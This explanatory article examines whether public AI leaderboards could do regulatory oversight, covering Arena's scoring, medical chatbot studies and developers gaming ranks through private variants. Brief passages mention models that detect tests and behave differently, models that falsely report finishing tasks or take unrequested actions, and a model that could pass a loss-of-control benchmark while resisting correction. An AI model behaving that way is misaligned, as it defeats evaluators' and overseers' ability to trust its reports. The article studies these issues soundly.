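# Can continuously updated public leaderboards serve as regulatory oversight of AI?

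## What leaderboards do and what regulators do

An AI leaderboard is a public table that scores or ranks AI systems on a shared test. Computer scientists have compared systems this way since the text-retrieval competitions of the early 1990s, but few people outside the field looked at the results until chatbots became popular. Developers now quote a model's rank when they release it, companies consult the tables before they buy, and journalists use them to report which laboratory is ahead.

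Many current leaderboards are living evaluations, meaning that their operators keep adding models, questions or scores after first publication. These leaderboards slightly resemble the monitoring regulators do of products already on sale, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's tracking of medical devices. Whether a leaderboard could do some or all of this monitoring depends on how it is produced and what the monitoring involves.

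### From tasks to a published rank

The operator of a leaderboard chooses tasks and a scoring rule, decides which models to include and with what settings, runs them, combines the results into one number per model and publishes the ranking. Each step involves a judgement. For example, a model that leads in mathematics may trail in following instructions, so the weight the operator gives each skill can determine which model ranks first.

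*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts AI tests by two features: where the questions come from and what decides whether an answer is good. The questions may be fixed or new, for instance taken from weekly programming contests. The answers may be checked against a known solution or judged by somebody's preference. Most tests combine fixed questions with known solutions, as in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is usually called a benchmark. Benchmarks cost little to run and anyone can repeat them. However, multiple-choice questions resemble few real conversations, many useful tasks have no single right answer, and published questions tend to end up in the data on which developers train later models, a problem researchers call contamination.

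Two operators of scored benchmarks have answered these weaknesses in nearly opposite ways. Epoch AI, a research organisation, aims to show everything on its Benchmarking Hub. *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes how Epoch AI stores the prompt, the model's reply and the score for every question, so that readers who doubt a result can look up individual answers. It runs the tests with Inspect, open-source software from the UK government. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing services, keeps its questions private. *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) introduced its SEAL leaderboards, which at first covered coding, mathematics, instruction following and use of several languages. Experts in each field write the prompts from scratch. A developer can read the prompts in its server logs once its model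 has answered them, so by default Scale admits a developer's models only the first time any of them is given the questions.

### Voting arenas and the Arena score

The best-known leaderboard ranks models by visitors' votes, without an answer key. It started at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. The company behind it has called itself Arena since 2026, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*. A visitor types any question, and two unnamed models reply. The visitor votes for the better reply, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and then learns which models wrote them. Votes cast after seeing the names do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. Arena (2026) put the total number of votes above 82 million.

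Counting wins would be a poor way to turn these votes into a table, since a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that assigns each competitor a hidden strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Software searches for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. Arena then stretches the strengths onto the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings, where a lead of D points means

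P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A model that leads another by 20 points should win about 53% of votes against it, since 1/(1 + 10^−0.05) = 0.529. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64% and a lead of 400 to 91%. In *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the Chinese finance portal 金融界 reported the Arena table for the second week of November 2026, in which two Google models held the top places with 1526 and 1522 points. A four-point lead gives an expected 50.6% of votes, so the portal rightly treated the two as tied.

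The method also ranks models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 20 points and B leads C by 20, the formula predicts that A will beat C about 56% of the time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain that such inferences are safe only if the battles are an unbiased sample, preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), and a chain of battles links every model to every other. They also found that the sample was biased in practice, because some developers could test many variants in private and publish only the best.

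Arena's ratings also assume that models do not change. Arena first used the Elo system, which updates a rating after each game and gives recent games more weight. This suits chess players, who improve or age. In December 2023, LMSYS (2023), the research group then running the site, announced the change to Bradley–Terry in its post *Chatbot Arena*. The group reasoned that most models do not change between votes, so all votes can go into one calculation regardless of their order. Ratings became steadier as a result.

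How much a rank means depends on the margin of error. Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, according to its published rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. If two closely matched models met each other 1,000 times, the 95% margin on the gap between them would still be about 22 points either way, which is more than the 20-point lead in the example above. Arena now shows this uncertainty by printing a rank spread beside each rank. The best rank a model could hold is one plus the number of other models whose whole interval lies above its own, and the worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. In a sample table of 2025 models in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 1098 points and an interval from 1082 to 1114. One model's interval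 lay entirely above that range and four lower-ranked models' intervals overlapped it, so its true rank among the ten models in the table could be anywhere from second to sixth.

A different formula might also have produced a different order. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test in which several rating systems were given part of the votes from two datasets, and their rankings were checked against win rates in the remaining votes. Glicko, a system from competitive video gaming, produced the most consistent results. Bradley–Terry could be accurate too, but only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Arena reweights its votes to correct for unequal sampling and says this makes its scores unbiased. Reweighting deals with the bias, but it cannot add votes for a model that few people have tried.

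### Five functions of oversight

Oversight of a product already in use breaks down into five functions, and a leaderboard on its own covers them very unevenly.

| Function | What a regulator does | What a leaderboard does by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a standard | Fixes a rule or threshold that the product must meet | Defines a test, with no pass mark |
| Obtaining information | Demands records, test results and reports of harm | Produces test results for any model the operator can reach |
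| Judging compliance | Decides whether this product meets the rule | Checks only the operator's own entry rules |
| Compelling correction | Orders a repair or withdrawal, or imposes a fine | Removes a model from the table |
| Answering to courts and the public | Gives reasons, faces appeals and legislative scrutiny | Publishes methods and data if the operator chooses |

Suppose a health insurer offers its members a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms. A leaderboard can show how often the underlying model answers medical questions correctly, how it compares with rivals, and whether the latest release did worse than the previous one. The leaderboard's operator needs only ordinary access to the model to test this, but can observe only how the model responds to prompts. The operator has no access to the insurer's complaint files or to the conversations in which members received bad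 advice, both of which a regulator with legal powers could demand.

It is less clear whether leaderboards set standards. The operator influences what developers regard as good performance by choosing the tasks. But ranks are relative, so the top model may be unfit for medical advice, or the tenth may be adequate. Arena scores are also relative, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between models' strengths. As Chiang and colleagues note, adding the same amount to every model's strength changes nothing. If every model in the table became equally worse at medical advice, the scores might not change. A benchmark result such as 90% of questions correct has a fixed meaning, so a regulator could base a threshold on it. Someone would still have to decide that 90% is enough for the insurer's chatbot and defend that decision to the people affected by the wrong answers.

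A leaderboard does little for compliance or correction. Arena removes a model from its table if the publicly released version differs from the one it tested beforehand, or if the developer withdraws access within 30 days, but removal doesn't take the product away from customers. For accountability, Arena voluntarily publishes its ranking code and a log of changes to its methods, so outsiders can check much of the arithmetic. But neither a developer who disputes a rank nor a patient who relied on one has a statutory right to appeal it.

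The regulator's column in the table describes powers, which regulators may lack the capacity to use. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined four common proposals for the United States: requiring developers to disclose facts about their systems, registering models, licensing them and auditing them. Disclosure and registration would give an agency information, licensing would tie permission to a standard, and auditing would test whether a system meets one. They asked whether the technology and institutions existed to carry out each proposal, and often found this doubtful. Writing after the 2023 federal executive order on AI, they found no agency with the position or resources to audit AI systems. Using outside auditors would require trusting their independence and accuracy, which the researchers considered notoriously difficult.

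### Substitute, input or complement

A leaderboard could be a substitute for regulation, an input to it, or a complement to it. As a substitute, it lets the government leave a class of AI products unregulated because public scores and the choices of informed customers make developers behave responsibly. As an input, it supplies evidence to a regulator that keeps its own powers. For example, a sharp fall in a model's medical score might lead the regulator to ask an insurer for its complaint records. As a complement, it has no formal link to regulation but puts additional pressure on developers through bad publicity and lost sales.

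These roles make different demands. A leaderboard used as a substitute has to perform all five functions, or its proponents have to show that the market performs the missing ones. One used as an input has to provide information good enough for an official to act on, but some errors are tolerable because the official can check it before doing anything drastic. One used as a complement needs an audience that cares about the score. A leaderboard that fails as a substitute could therefore still work in the other two roles, and one that changes developers' behaviour may still be unable to replace a regulator.

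### The case for leaderboards

Proponents first argue that leaderboards are faster than regulation. Epoch AI can often add a new model on the day of its release, while a legislature needs months or years to write a rule. AI products change so often that a slow examination may describe a product no longer on sale.

They are also cheap to run. Arena's visitors supply both the questions and the judgements in return for free use of the models. A leaderboard also gives every listed model the same test under the same rules, whereas a developer reporting its own results can pick the benchmarks and settings that favour its models. Scale AI gave inconsistent reporting as one of its reasons for starting SEAL. The Next Web (2026) observed that vendors' claims often fail to match reliability in real use, and that it is slow and expensive for buyers to run their own tests. A shared leaderboard saves each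 buyer from repeating that work.

Openness would be the hardest advantage for an agency to match. Outsiders can read Epoch AI's logs question by question, or download Arena's code and some of its votes and recompute the ranking. Anyone who finds a mistake can report it publicly the same day.

Leaderboards also cover many models. Singh and colleagues counted 243 models from 42 developers on Arena between January 2024 and April 2025. Given what Guha and colleagues found about the agencies, probably no regulator had examined most of these. Guha and colleagues also worry that licensing would favour large established companies, which can afford the paperwork. A leaderboard can list a small developer's free model next to Google's without a new law. It also doesn't require prior agreement on what "trustworthy" means, because an operator can publish several measures and let readers choose.

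Live voting also tests models on what people currently use AI for, because the questions come from people who want answers. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. When Arena raised $200 million in October 2026, it argued that a fixed benchmark stops working once a model can detect that it is being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in actual use. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Arena had begun to take on this role with a new ranking for alignment, meaning whether models behave as people intend. The ranking looks at whether a model takes actions the user never requested, attributes statements to the wrong source, or falsely reports that it has finished a task. These failures are much closer to a safety regulator's concerns than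 people's preferences between replies are.

Some support for third-party testing comes from people with no leaderboard of their own. In Scale's launch announcement, Craig Martell, a former chief digital and AI officer of the US Department of Defense, argued that government agencies and the public need an independent tester before they can trust AI systems. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, pointed out that companies have an incentive to game leaderboards and concluded that outside organisations should run private tests. Both were endorsing a commercial product, but neither argument depends on Scale doing the testing.

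Leaderboards could substitute for regulators, the argument goes, because developers want the top rank, which customers and investors look at. If a leaderboard measures safety as well as skill, competing for rank pushes developers to make safer products with every release, without an inspector. For most models, the realistic alternative is no outside examination, which a leaderboard can easily improve on.

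Nearly all of these advantages concern the second of the five functions, obtaining information. For scores to do more than inform, and in some respects even for them to inform, six conditions have to hold:

1. The score measures what matters in use. Arena's main ranking records which reply people prefer, and, as The Next Web pointed out, that differs from which reply is correct. A member of the insurer's plan may well prefer a confident wrong answer about chest pain to a cautious right one.
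2. The score resists gaming. Developers must be unable to raise it without a matching improvement in the product, however much money rides on the rank.
3. The score rests on sound tests, with correct answer keys, questions that have not leaked into training data, and enough questions or votes to tell one model from the next.
4. The score belongs to the deployed version. Arena itself warned in 2023 that the behaviour of models on their developers' servers can change without notice. The insurer, for its part, will have added its own instructions, documents and filters to whatever model the leaderboard tested.
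5. The score comes from an independent body. Arena sells evaluations to the laboratories that it ranks, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put the annualised revenue from that business at $100 million.
6. The score has consequences. Someone who sees a bad result must be able and willing to act on it, whether that is a customer who leaves, a developer who repairs the model, or an official with the power to order the repair.

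## Whether a test score predicts harm in use

A regulator can use a leaderboard only if its scores have some connection with what happens to people. This connection is called validity, and a score is valid for a purpose if it supports the conclusion people draw from it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, gives the example of an intelligence test. A model that does well on a valid test is in some sense intelligent, but a high score on an invalid one may be irrelevant or even misleading.

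A test that is valid for one purpose may not be valid for another. A multiple-choice medical exam may measure medical knowledge well but poorly predict whether the insurer's chatbot will get a member with chest pain to hospital in time, because the member may leave out a symptom, stop reading halfway or ignore good advice.

### Rank, level and risk

A score can express a model's rank among its rivals, its absolute level on the test, or the risk of using it for a particular job. Suppose the insurer is choosing between two chatbots, and 100 of the 10,000 questions its members send each month describe an emergency. Chatbot A answers 95% of all questions correctly and chatbot B 85%, so A ranks first. But suppose A tells 20 of the 100 emergency patients to stay at home and B tells only 2, while B's other mistakes send healthy people to a doctor they don't need. B is then less dangerous, although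 it makes three times as many mistakes.

A regulator deciding whether the insurer may keep its chatbot usually needs to know the risk of harm. That risk depends on who asks the questions, how bad the errors are, whether anyone catches them, and what members would do without the chatbot. A leaderboard that tests only the underlying model does not measure most of these factors.

Some researchers report dangerous errors separately from overall accuracy. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), each chatbot sorted 112 written cases into four levels of urgency. The main result was the share of emergencies that a chatbot rated as less urgent. Overall accuracy, averaged across the four levels, was a secondary result. A chatbot that sent everyone to emergency care would score only 25% for accuracy but miss no emergencies. It would waste a lot of hospital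 time, but a person in crisis would be safer with it than with many chatbots that rank higher.

Measured results also show how much an AI system's rank can differ from its risk. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a public medical leaderboard built on 100 cases, each with ten variants. The cases came from questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for benefit and harm. An error counted as severe only if all three raters called it severe. Depending on the AI system, following its advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases.

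Even a 2.9% rate of potential for severe harm, about one consultation in 34, may be too high for a product that patients use without a doctor. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice, and it might be acceptable in a clinic that cannot reach a specialist and whose doctors check every recommendation. This comparison somewhat favors the AI systems, since few of these patients would have received no care. On the other hand, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and the automatic grader often counted an action as omitted when the reply implied it. A doctor reading the reply might have filled in the gap.

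### The Systemic Risk Index

The EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, released in September 2026, is an attempt to build a leaderboard around the risks that concern a regulator. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) explain its design in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. The index scores 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The researchers grouped these benchmarks under the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act:

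- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions
- loss of human control over a model.

The researchers linked each benchmark to a specific harm and then each harm to one of the four risks, because the legal categories are broader than what most benchmarks test. Some of the links are weak. The grade for loss of control rests on a single benchmark of forced-choice questions about whether the model wants power, resources or survival. A model could pick the reassuring option every time and still resist correction during a real task. Under harmful manipulation, one test attributes a well-known quotation to the wrong author and checks whether the model objects, which seems very different from changing the beliefs of a population. The researchers accept that the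 links involve judgement and that experts may disagree with them.

The testing procedure is more careful than that of most leaderboards. A model first answers each item as published, but this answer does not count towards its grade because the item may have been in its training data. The model then answers four altered versions. One paraphrases the request, one switches it between formal and casual language, and one reframes it, for instance by asking how somebody would carry it out. In the fourth, the tester asks the model after its reply whether it is sure. Finally, the researchers place the request in a simulated workplace, with documents, earlier messages and a system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model). A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would with real users, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures this problem in leading models.

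In one example, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused a plain request to build an AI that would spread propaganda against feminist movements, but complied when a supposed political consultant made the same request with meeting notes attached. The effect of context varied widely between models. On the published questions, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Flash scored 81 out of 100 for safety and Z.ai's GLM 5 scored 80. In the workplace scenarios, Qwen fell to 64 and GLM rose to 86. Someone comparing the two models on the published questions alone would have learned almost nothing about this 22-point gap.

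The dashboard has an average view, which averages a model's scores across all the altered versions and scenarios, and a worst-case view, which averages only the model's lowest score on each item. Switching to the worst case lowered the 18 models' scores by between 14 and 37 points. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 lost the least, falling from 88 to 73, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost the most, falling from 72 to 36. Google's Gemma 4 31B was level with that Llama model on the average view but 14 points ahead in the worst case.

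Part of the fall from the average score to the worst-case score is due to arithmetic. Suppose a model fails one time in ten at random, whichever of the five versions of an item it gets. Its average score is 90. The chance that it passes all five versions is 0.9^5, or 59%, so its worst-case score is 59 even though no version is particularly hard for it. The worst case still matters for someone who wants help with a cyberattack, because they can rephrase the request until one version works. A patient will more often ask once, so the average is probably the better measure for that use.

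Readers of the dashboard can also choose how much a model's capability counts against it. The formula is

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score, c is capability on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and w is the weight on capability, from 0 to 1. Take a capable model with s = 80 and c = 60, and a weaker one with s = 60 and c = 20.

| Weight on capability | Capable model | Weaker model |
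|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 80 | 60 |
| w = 0.5 | √(80 × 40) ≈ 57 | √(60 × 80) ≈ 69 |
| w = 1 | 40 | 80 |

The two models swap places at a weight of about 0.29, although neither model has changed. It makes sense to count capability as a danger for weapons questions, because a weak model that agrees to help may not help much. The insurer's chatbot needs nearly the opposite rule, since a model that knows little medicine gives worse advice. No single weight suits both uses, so the regulator would have to decide which use it was judging before it could interpret the table.

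Refusals create a similar problem. Emmerson and colleagues point out that a model that refused to write any code would look perfectly safe on cyber offence. They therefore display a separate test of whether models answer legitimate security questions, but don't count it towards the grade. Anthropic, the provider with the best overall grade, scored 55 on this test, while Mistral, with the worst, scored 99. A hospital's security team might reasonably prefer Mistral's model despite its grade.

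The researchers used two language models to grade replies to items with no fixed answer, and checked those grades against people's. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The two AI graders reached 0.83 with each other and 0.78 and 0.79 with human raters, while the humans reached 0.82 with each other. On manipulation, the AI graders' agreement with the humans was lower, at 0.66 and 0.71. These are respectable figures for reliability, meaning whether different graders reach the same verdict. But graders can agree perfectly that a reply breaks a rule even when the rule has little to do with harm.

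A human rater also compared 96 altered requests with their originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. For manipulation, the share was 67%. Rewordings that fail to test the same harm matter most in worst-case scoring, where a single one can decide an item's score.

Twenty-one volunteers explored the dashboard and filled in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent. Twelve agreed the dashboard makes clear that one overall score is not enough to call an organisation safe. The sample was small, and because the volunteers rated their own understanding, their actual understanding may be worse. Emmerson and colleagues say that the index does not certify any model as safe or legally compliant, but a journalist or customer who sees a B+ could easily miss that.

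### Chatbots alone and chatbots with patients

The Systemic Risk Index mostly measures what models will do when asked. The harm from a medical chatbot also depends a lot on the person using it. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year.

Andrew Bean and colleagues tested directly whether a model's medical knowledge reaches such people, in a randomised study published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls it the largest user study of its kind. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out. The 1,298 participants had to identify what might be wrong and choose what to do next, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Some used one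 of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used any other method they liked, and most chose a search engine.

Given the full scenario, the models alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of cases, according to figures quoted in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026). People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%. The gap was smaller for choosing the next step, at about 56% for the models alone and 44% for people using them, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The control group identified the condition more than 40% of the time, significantly more often than the chatbot users, and chose the next step about as well as they did.

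So a leaderboard that reported 95% would have been accurate about the models but badly misleading about how much they helped people. It would also have reported the less useful measure, because whether a patient goes to hospital matters more than whether they can name the disease. Even the models alone got the hospital decision right little more than half the time.

Much of the loss came from the conversation between participants and the model. Participants often did not know which details the model needed, and they struggled to tell the good suggestions from the bad ones in its replies. Some ignored a correct diagnosis. Science News describes two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, who both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and the model advised immediate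 care. The other called the headache terrible, and the model suggested it was a migraine and advised rest in a dark room.

The study has two important limits. The participants were acting out scenarios, so they may have tried less hard or been less frightened than real patients. The models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, thinks more medical knowledge would not have helped much, because the models already had enough. But a newer model could also be better at asking questions, which would address the problem he identified.

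### Evidence from newer models

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four medical cases that open with a vague message and become alarming later. In 9 of 12 runs, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In one case, a patient who reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin. None of the models asked about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply. However, when a patient later announced a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep, the models corrected it in 8 of 9 runs.

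The researchers then added a short instruction telling the models to ask the questions most likely to change the urgency before giving advice. The number of runs with early home-care advice fell from 9 to none, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medicines. Four cases are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, but they suggest that newer models still have the weakness found at Oxford and that product designers can partly correct it.

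A larger test led to a dispute about how to measure harm. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health product on 60 cases they had written. They varied details such as the patient's race and whether friends had played down the symptoms, and collected 960 replies. In 33 of 64 replies to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. Those 64 replies covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the product made no such errors in 128 replies. Adding those replies would reduce the error rate to 17%, so the reported rate depended heavily on the choice of cases.

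The answer format mattered too. The test had required the product to choose one of four letters and forbidden it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) varied these rules in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. On the team's own asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter, and in 100% when they could write freely. On the original cases, however, six models did worse in free text, under-triaging 50% of the emergencies compared with 17% under the original rules. All the free-text errors were recommendations to seek care the same day, which the graders had to put in the 24-to-48-hour category.

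The results from Fraile Navarro and colleagues mean that a regulator should distrust any single harm rate from a test like this until someone has repeated the test with different wording and a different answer format. They do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the researchers did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

Trials with doctors are more encouraging. Wu and colleagues gave 101 US physicians six cases each and let them use a GPT-5.4 chatbot on some. The doctors wrote better treatment plans with AI, unlike the members of the public in the Oxford study, who did no better with a chatbot. They still scored below many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out some of the chatbot's good suggestions. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians used a model without being warned that it was wrong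 on some questions. The model raised their accuracy overall but also led them to accept wrong answers. A higher-scoring model might make this worse if users check it less.

The most realistic of the newer studies took place inside Google's health app (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*). It analysed 866 conversations with 802 adults, most of whom were preparing for a real appointment. Some participants got a basic chatbot with minimal instructions, and others got a structured one that led them through a fixed series of steps. Both ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Clinicians judged the preparation comprehensive in 67% of the structured conversations they reviewed and 51% of the basic ones. Among participants who answered a survey, 74% felt prepared after the structured version and 57% after the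 basic one. Medical safety was similarly high in both.

A leaderboard of models would have given these two products the same score. The study is also relevant to rankings by vote, such as Arena's, because the patients' ratings had no significant correlation with the clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it does not show whether chatbots help people more than a search engine does. None of these newer studies repeats the Oxford design with current models, and it is unclear how much of the original gap remains.

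### Closing the gap between tests and use

Defenders of leaderboards have a good case that all this is evidence against bad tests, and that operators can build better ones. NOHARM's questions come from real consultations, and its scores weight dangerous errors more heavily than trivial ones. The Systemic Risk Index revealed differences between models that the original benchmarks had missed. In some of their runs, Hua and colleagues had a second language model play a patient who revealed facts only when asked. Such a test is practical to repeat for every new release, and it targets one of the main causes of the failures at Oxford. Some errors are also acceptable if a leaderboard is used only as an input to regulation.

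Realistic tests take longer, and speed was one of the leaderboard's main advantages. Google's study of one model ran from November 2025 to May 2026. Simulated patients are faster, but someone has to check that they behave like real ones. Without that check, the simulation could have the same validity problem as the test questions.

A sensible compromise would be to use slower studies of actual harm to check whether leaderboard scores predict it. The insurer could record how many members went to an emergency department after its chatbot told them to stay at home, and compare that number across several versions of the chatbot. If versions with better scores consistently had fewer such cases, the regulator would have reason to treat a falling score as a warning, at least for that product and those patients. If there was no relation, the regulator could stop using the leaderboard for this purpose.

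Very little research has checked whether test scores predict harm in use. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, included only four studies of tools that advise patients on how urgently they need care. All four tools followed fixed rules or decision trees, and none used machine learning. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians found 5% to 13% of chatbot replies to real patients' questions unsafe, but an unsafe reply does not necessarily injure a patient. Insurers, hospitals and developers hold most of the data needed to link unsafe replies to injuries.

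## How developers can raise a rank without improving the product

Gaming a leaderboard means raising a score or rank without a matching improvement in the product. The usual explanation is Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Developers have little reason to work on their rank if nobody acts on the leaderboard. They have more reason once customers and investors consult it, and would have still more if a regulator attached legal consequences to a score.

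A developer can raise its rank through selective reporting, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. It can also train towards the test, by fitting a model to the kind of question the leaderboard uses, or manipulate the votes or the list of entries, for instance by paying people to vote for its model. Selective reporting and training towards the test are harder to stop than buying votes, which is plainly dishonest, because they often break no rule and a developer may do both while sincerely trying to build a better product.

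### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, is the most thorough study of selective reporting and analysed 2 million Arena battles between 243 models from 42 developers. Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names, see the results and then decide which to release. Only the released model's score appeared on the leaderboard.

To find out who used this option, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They traced 27 variants to Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Including variants on Arena's separate image leaderboard, Meta's total was 43. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories. Models sometimes name the wrong maker, so a few of these attributions may be mistaken, but Arena did not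 dispute Meta's total in its published reply.

The NeurIPS version of Singh and colleagues' paper, which does not name the company, adds that the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second. Arena later complained that Meta had not made it clear enough that this model was customised to please voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Eight of the study's 13 researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. The researchers disclose that they began the work after noticing that a Cohere model seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals. Cohere would benefit from rules that held back Meta and Google, and that is a reason to check which findings depend on the researchers' assumptions.

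### How much selection adds to a score

A developer can get a higher score without a better model by entering many variants and publishing only the highest result. Suppose it enters 27 variants, each with a true Arena score of 1,400. Each measured score will differ from the true one by a random amount because it is based on a sample of votes. With about 1,200 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents, the standard error, or typical size of that difference, is about 10 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be 2.0 standard errors too high, so the developer can publish a score of about 1,420 for a model whose true score is 1,400.

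In general,

expected best score = true score + standard error × m(n)

where m(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Equally good variants tested | m(n) | Average excess of the best score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Few users would notice a 20-point difference in quality, but it can move a model up several places in a table whose top two models are only four points apart. Most of the gain comes from the first few variants, so a limit of three variants, which Singh and colleagues suggest as an example, would still inflate the score by about 8 points.

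New votes gradually dilute the error. If the 1,200 test votes stay in the calculation and the released model collects 1,200 more, the excess falls by half, to 10 points. After 10,800 new votes, it falls to 2. An operator could remove the error at once by scoring the released model only on new votes. This is practical, as Arena did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on several leaderboards using only recent votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

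In practice, variants also differ in quality. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best measured score among 27 will then be about 28 points above the family's average, and half of that will be luck. New votes will remove the luck, leaving a real lead of about 14 points. But this lead shows only that Arena's voters prefer the variant, which may write in a warmer tone than the others and be no better at telling the insurer's members when to go to hospital.

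Singh and colleagues also tested this on the live site. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is well within chance, but a developer free to publish either score would choose the higher one.

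### Data access and removed models

Private variants also give developers data, because each battle sends a real person's question to the developers of both models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Some of the imbalance came from how often Arena chose each model. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while the startup Reka never exceeded 3.3%.

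These questions are useful for training because people ask some of them again. About 7% of the prompts that Cohere's models received from Arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To measure the possible benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training data from Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and had GPT-4o judge the replies.

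| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice academic exam, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gain was specific to Arena. That may be too harsh, since a model that answers people's questions better has arguably improved, and a multiple-choice exam could easily miss the improvement. But Arena's visitors are not typical of the public. The researchers mention a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Training on such questions could make a model better for programmers without helping the insurer.

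The study also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, mostly without notice to their developers, although Arena's official list named only 47 retired models. This affected 88% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source ones and 80% of proprietary ones. These removals are not gaming, because developers do not control them, but they can still distort the ranks. A removed model is ranked on its answers to older questions, and visitors' questions change over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through, as the questions changed, altered the order of the whole table.

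### Arena's reply and what it changed

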